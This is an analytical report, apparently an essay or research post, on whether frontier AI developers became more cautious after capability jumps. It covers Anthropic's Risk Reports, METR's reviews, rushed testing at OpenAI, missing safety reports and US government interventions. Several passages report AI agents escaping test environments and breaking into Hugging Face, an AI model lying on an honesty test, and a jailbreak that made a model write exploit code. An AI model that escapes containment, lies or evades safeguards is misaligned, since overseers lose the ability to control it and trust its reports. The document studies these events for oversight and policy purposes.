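However, a duty to publish a risk is weaker than a duty to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, but no outsider can block the model.

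Outside reviewers can still publicly challenge Anthropic's safety claims. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's first Risk Report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff about their model use. METR thought the sample was too small, disliked how the questions were framed, and had found in earlier research that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, a possibility that had become the main issue by autumn.

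### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic worries about automated research because an AI that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Its models would cross the policy's threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" would also cross it, meaning that AI improves at twice its fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic measures the earlier rate over at least three generations of models.

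Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the increase in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic adjusted this definition in April and again in July. The July edition excludes cases in which AI tools contribute enormously but overall progress stays steady because another constraint, such as a shortage of computing power, limits it. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue. This is a sensible way to look for runaway progress, but it also lets the company rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

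The next Risk Report, on August 14, covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the change. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its main software. It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

### METR's two November reports

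METR studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and received test scores for unreleased models, but did not use those models. On November 5, it estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is broader than METR's claim, because a model can get much better at tasks with clear answers without improving as much at choosing what to research.

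The public evidence for the estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty about each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

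Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two, partly because of evidence Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

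Cotra estimated that doubling the rate of progress takes much more than double the research labor. Progress comes from both software and computing power, so if AI speeds up only the software, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so she guessed that AI was already making researchers about ten times as productive.

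Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But if Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic's threshold gives a late warning, because AI may do most AI research work before overall progress doubles.

METR's second report compared Anthropic's August statements with what the company had known. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version of the Risk Report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

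Neither Anthropic nor METR could measure the speed-up precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.03, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's policy set the threshold at two. The private version conveyed the uncertainty, while the public one made the company sound safely below the threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so it objected to how Anthropic described the speed-up, not to the decision to keep using the models.

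Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since many outside experts also expected less acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also pointed out that data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely, so outsiders could not have applied Anthropic's threshold properly.

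Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### What crossing the threshold required

Early in the week of METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as its policy allows. METR's estimate did not force this decision, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. If Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow before late 2025, METR's figure would overstate the acceleration.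 Anthropic could have used that uncertainty to wait longer, so declaring the threshold met counts in its favor, although it did so only after an outside evaluator had examined the private numbers.

The 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to protect the weights from states once a model crossed this threshold, and a pause if that security was not ready. The current policy includes security of about that strength only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious research on security, complete logs of important AI development, and better tests of its safeguards and its models' alignment. Anthropic must also get a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. It is unclear whether any existing model counts, because Anthropic's statement was about future models.

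The promises to delay probably did not apply either. Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, but a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which met OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. There was also no strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next pretraining run, partly because it judged that its security was not good enough. The delay was more than its current policy seems to require, but probably much less than the 2025 policy would have required, since protection against states could take years to build. Even under the 2025 policy, Anthropic might have avoided the longer pause by using the exception for when rivals were careless, but it would have had to do so publicly and acknowledge how dangerous AI had become.

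## Where testing and disclosure were cut short

A developer with a strict policy can still be careless by rushing its tests or publishing the results late. Such cases are some of the strongest evidence against the caution hypothesis, especially when they involve a company's most capable model. The best-known cases concern OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023, four months after launching GPT-4, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI smarter than all humans combined. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." This fitted the caution hypothesis well, since OpenAI was committing more resources to safety soon after a capability jump.

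According to half a dozen sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller quarterly allocation, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Until it disbanded the team, OpenAI could therefore have claimed that it still had three years to deliver. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, that 20% would be 2.5% of the total by 2026.

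Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Office politics probably also contributed. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its most influential advocate. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

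Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company's safety efforts had to grow as the stakes of its models rose. They wanted to rely more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. This is close to a promise to respond to risks as they appear, and it made the quality of OpenAI's tests more important.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month, its first major chance to use the Preparedness Framework it had published in December. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

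OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed." The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities. If the tests had found anything alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company held back some audio and visual features at first and reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

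These preparations make the case less serious than the party makes it seem. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of them told the Post that OpenAI had skipped a required test. The main loss was time to think about the results. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time for its analysis. A fallback model is useful if a result is clearly alarming, but staff would still need time to investigate an ambiguous one.

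The sources blamed the launch date and did not name a rival OpenAI was trying to beat. The company promised to allow more time in future.

### From months to days

Less than a year later, testers again complained about a lack of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cited sources who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Their account is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than exists for GPT-4o.

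The reports compared the few days of testing for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with six months for GPT-4. This probably exaggerates the cut, because OpenAI spent part of those six months making GPT-4 safer rather than testing it.

OpenAI defended itself mainly by pointing to automation. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If software can run thousands of test questions through a model and grade the answers overnight, a developer can finish in days the testing that once took people weeks, without being less thorough.

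But automation does not explain why OpenAI left out some tests. A developer can train a copy of a model on specialized material, then test how much the copy could help someone make a biological weapon. This fine-tuning shows what a determined person might get out of the model, but it requires special data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but, according to the Financial Times, had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

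OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it had disclosed its methods. But in February 2025 the company had said its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and in April it reported that o3 had not reached the company's High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Omitting fine-tuning still mattered, because a test that draws out more of a model's capabilities is most valuable when the model may be just below a threshold.

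Automated tests are also better at measuring known dangers than at finding new ones. According to a tester cited by Windows Central, some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a developer that stopped after a week would have missed them.

OpenAI has also given testers snapshots from before the end of training, which saves time. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had tested. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

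Since GPT-4, OpenAI has improved outside testing by working with more organizations and letting them use their own methods, though each may have had less time. Brief tests can still be useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, AISI needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before the release. Short testing periods are less of a problem for finding jailbreaks than for finding faults that appear only in long tasks.

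### Models released without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report with any major model more powerful than the best existing ones. It made similar promises to the G7 countries and at the 2024 summit in Seoul. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

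Google published a six-page model card on April 16. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that the card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added that outside testers had been involved but did not name them. Google published a longer report in late June.

Google told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, but that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release. AISI therefore could not warn Google before the public could use the model.

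In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A Google spokesperson had told Fortune in April that it was "inaccurate" to say the company had broken its commitments. Google also said it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Google labeled the March version "experimental" and the April version a "preview," but PauseAI considered them essentially the same model. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would remove the ambiguity these labels create.

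If Google described its tests accurately, it cut back on disclosure but not on testing. That is less dangerous than cutting back on testing, but outsiders could not check the tests while people were already using the model. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, attributed falling standards across the industry to pressure on companies to be first and best. She spoke as an informed outsider and did not claim to know why this report was late.

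Google seems to have improved since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dates for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro that match their release dates.

OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched on April 14, 2025, is easier to defend. AllSides (2025) relayed its explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model." OpenAI argued that o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, although it released those models two days after GPT-4.1. The White House promise applied only to models more powerful than the best existing ones, so OpenAI probably did not break it. Since GPT-4.1 was not a clear capability jump, the case is also weak evidence against the caution hypothesis. It mainly shows how much disclosure depends on a company's right to decide which of its models count as frontier models.

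xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 was worse. Grok 4 was the company's most capable model, and xAI had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. It released the model without a system card and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless." Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was that nobody outside xAI could tell whether the model needed more safeguards.

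xAI did eventually publish a card. By August it had acknowledged that Grok 4 might help extremists make biological weapons, so people had been using the model for weeks before the company disclosed one of its most serious dangers.

Musk has called AI a threat to humanity's existence since at least 2014, yet his company, xAI, did not publish a routine report on time. Sutskever's explanation for carelessness, a failure to imagine powerful AI, is therefore hard to apply to xAI. If Musk's fear is sincere, it was not enough to prevent the delay.

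### Developers as judges of their own rules

By 2026, disputes were more often about what a developer's own safety framework required. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required for such a model. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

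OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous." It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model was both skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gave the Midas Project's side, pointing out that OpenAI had no robust way to measure a model's ability to work alone, and that both Mowshowitz and Adler thought the wording was clear.

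OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the report it published with the model. But a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on an ability the company cannot measure well. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed that the danger these safeguards addressed was real. The agents in that attack ran on different models, however, so applying the stricter interpretation to GPT-5.3-Codex might not have prevented it.

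Gallagher describes two similar disputes:

- **Google:** On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model improves materially. Google first said that its tests of the older model still applied, then that it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been using the new model all along.
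- **xAI:** In August 2025 xAI announced that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit.

The xAI case is the clearer of the two, because the company had published a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. xAI's excuse is also weak, because a coding agent that lies about its work can do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation, since people let the agent change their software.

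Anthropic's experience suggests that strict rules can also distort testing. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had put Anthropic under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. A company that must stop if a test finds such abilities has a reason to hope the test doesn't find them. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. His account is still better evidence of competitive pressure than most, since he was describing his own company.

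The Midas Project thought OpenAI might have broken the law as well as its own policy, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that investors valued at $730 billion. Companies can also write a less demanding framework for legal purposes. Gallagher reported that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that was much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and did not tie particular safeguards to its risk levels.

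### New cases in the summer of 2026

Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. As with Grok 4 nearly a year earlier, it launched its best model without a safety report. *Model Drop* noted that the company had published model cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 but had none for Grok 4.5 at launch. The Midas Project argued that this might violate SB 53's rule on transparency reports.

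Musk presented Grok 4.5 as a cheaper and faster rival to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). This shows that he was competing for Anthropic's customers, but not that competition is why the report is missing. Producing the report would have cost SpaceXAI little compared with training the model.

OpenAI's failure that July was in how it ran its tests. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company in August that it had not confirmed that its test environment was actually isolated. A company that tests for hacking without checking this can cause the harm it is trying to measure. More testing is therefore not always safer, and judging OpenAI by the number of tests it ran would have made it look careful.

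The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI revealed its role in the break-in even though the incident did not meet California's criteria for mandatory disclosure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their agents within days. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

### How the AI Safety Index compares developers

The cases so far involve only a few companies, and critics are more likely to notice failures than tests that went well. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers a broader comparison. Its Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

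- **Risk assessment (6 indicators):** tests for dangerous abilities, including those by outsiders.
- **Current harms (9):** safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4):** how companies identify, measure and manage risks.
- **Existential safety (4):** plans and research for controlling much more powerful AI.
- **Governance (4):** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
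- **Information sharing (10):** openness about models, risks and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. The four indicators for existential safety therefore count together as much as the ten for information sharing.

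| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
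| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Only Meta's grade rose between the two editions, and four companies' grades fell. Some of these changes are small. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the report lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its practices did not.

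Anthropic's grade stayed the same even though it had the largest capability jump of the period, with Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that developers become more cautious after capability jumps, because many indicators, such as whistleblower protection, have little to do with how a company handles a dangerous new model. The institute also could not grade the security of model weights, about which companies disclose very little.

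The grades also leave out the break-in at Hugging Face, the training pauses that followed and Anthropic's delay of its next model, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment weeks before its agents escaped from one of its tests. But OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use," and the institute advised it to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand.

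The panel is not neutral, either. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This may make the grades harsh overall, but it explains the differences between companies less well.

### Does caution reach every developer?

The three companies that have usually had the best models also have the best safety grades, averaging 2.3 compared with about 0.75 for the other six. This roughly fits the caution hypothesis, since the leaders see dangerous abilities first. But the grades alone cannot separate that hypothesis from two other explanations: leading companies can better afford large safety teams, and in the racing model a team that is behind has more reason to take risks.

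Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with more tests, a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks, but criticized it for suppressing dissent. They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI also received a failing grade for current harms, partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. It did not return the survey, which may have lowered its grade further.

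Meta's and xAI's models had fairly similar capabilities. When both companies released new models in July, the Center for AI Safety judged each comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year. If seeing powerful AI were enough to make a company careful, both companies should have moved in the same direction. Their leaders' priorities probably mattered more than small differences in capability.

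DeepSeek's failing grade fits the caution hypothesis more easily. The company had no model among the ten best when the institute chose the companies in April, so its staff may have seen fewer alarming results. Like Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, it had not published a safety framework. The institute explained Chinese regulation to reviewers so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by the documents that American ones publish. It concluded that DeepSeek's grade largely reflected those regulations rather than the company's own initiative.

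Mistral, a French company, ranked last in its first appearance in the Index. Reviewers criticized its weak benchmark results and said its leaders downplayed the risks of advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes developers of open models. Its customers can download the weights and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. Mistral considers it more dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

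The objection has some merit. One indicator, for example, scores companies on whether they stop customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is extremely hard to prevent once customers have the weights. But an open developer can still test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher than Mistral. Open developers also have reason to test more before release, because they cannot take the weights back if outsiders later find that a model is dangerous.

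The nine companies the institute graded for the Index did not include the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, according to the Center for AI Safety.

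## What caused the caution: capability, incidents, governments or business interests

Some developers became more careful in 2026, but their models' growing power was not the only change that year. AI agents broke into other companies' computers, the US government began to intervene in releases, and Anthropic and OpenAI made plans to sell shares to the public. Developers' sense of their own models' power may therefore not have been the main cause of their caution.

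People who doubt that capability caused the caution disagree about what did. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, credited Trump's leadership when AI companies signed a safety accord in September, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also pointed to the government, but thought companies were giving in to a threat. Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing," according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026).

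These explanations predict different things. If governments were the cause, developers would have tightened their practices after an order or a request. If accidents were the cause, they would have done so only after one. If business interests were the cause, their caution would have helped their business or done it little harm.

### How Washington began to review new models

After Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order, his administration showed little interest in testing models until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On May 5, the administration announced that several developers would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, according to EY. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* names those three companies as parties to the voluntary agreements.

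On May 21, Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject with technology executives present, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that the country was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead." Competition can evidently make a government less cautious, too.

He signed a revised order on June 2. It set up a voluntary program in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Their lobbying counts against the hypothesis that capability jumps make developers more cautious, since it came only weeks after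 the largest jump yet in AI models' hacking ability.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. Another clause rules out reading the program as a licensing requirement for new models.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the ban the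 first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

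Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploitation task to eight less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI. All eight produced the same demonstration.

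The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restore the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

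Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The government clearly caused these changes. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report relayed by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Whether the changes made anyone much safer is less clear. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier stopped Fable 5 from doing something attackers could already do with weaker models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily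 strong.

Anthropic has an interest in this account being believed, and the government's letter contained no evidence to compare it with. The dispute did show that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, while a method that unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities would score high.

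### The request to delay GPT-5.6

The release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest evidence that a government can make a developer more cautious, because OpenAI said what it would otherwise have done. When the company offered the model to a small group of partners on June 26, Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone that day.

The request that OpenAI limit its next model release came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman told staff officials were approving access "customer by customer." Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20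 initial partners. The government approved a general release on July 8, and OpenAI opened the model to the public the next day.

OpenAI had been ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol by its own standards. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the model had not reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not complete one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of chip time trying to break its own safeguards, equivalent to running 10,000 chips for about three days.

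OpenAI called the 13-day delay voluntary and said that complying was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default." The Center for American Progress, which opposes much of Trump's agenda, replied that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, since a company that expects an order may choose to agree before it is issued.

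OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards during the delay, while it was in talks with officials. But according to Fortune (2026), Altman did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot judge how much they helped.

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that the country now had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. The lack of consistent rules is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because a developer that does not know what officials are looking for has more reason to stay on good terms with them than to fix any particular danger.

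In early August the administration finished the framework for its voluntary program but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that developers would have to keep a model in a secure environment during the 30-day review, and that their own employees would have limited access to it. If the report is correct, the program would delay release and also slow developers' internal use of the model, which few rules from outside the companies do.

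### What the laws and the accord changed

Written laws explain less of the caution than these improvised measures do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York has also legislated on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice asks signatories to write a safety framework, submit it to regulators and publish a summary if that would help reduce the risks.

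The European duties began in August 2025, and California passed its law a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted frameworks more than a year earlier, so the laws cannot have caused them to do so. Governments did have some earlier influence through the promises they obtained from companies, including Meta, at summits.

The laws made it harder to abandon the practice. They left developers free to choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, and within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic was able to drop its general promise to pause. Not everyone complied with the law, since SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 that July without a safety report. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

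The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came later still. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

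- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start."

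Sacks's claim that Trump's leadership brought this about does not fit the dates well. By then, OpenAI had paused training twice and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators. Basu presented the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, so in that account the incidents prompted the government to act. The accord may still matter for companies that had done less, because it commits Meta and xAI to outside audits that they had not promised before in this form.

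### Publicity and scarce computing power

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention and advertises how capable the product is, as Altman complained about Mythos Preview. But within days of that complaint, he offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer limits on security work, only to vetted security teams. The two restrictions differed because the public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had evidently concluded that some hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release.

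Anthropic responds to such suspicions by saying that its safeguards hurt its business. In June it wrote that its rule on keeping customers' data "carries real costs for us with customers." Anthropic probably welcomed the publicity, but the danger was real. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, which is better evidence because it does not depend on Anthropic's word.

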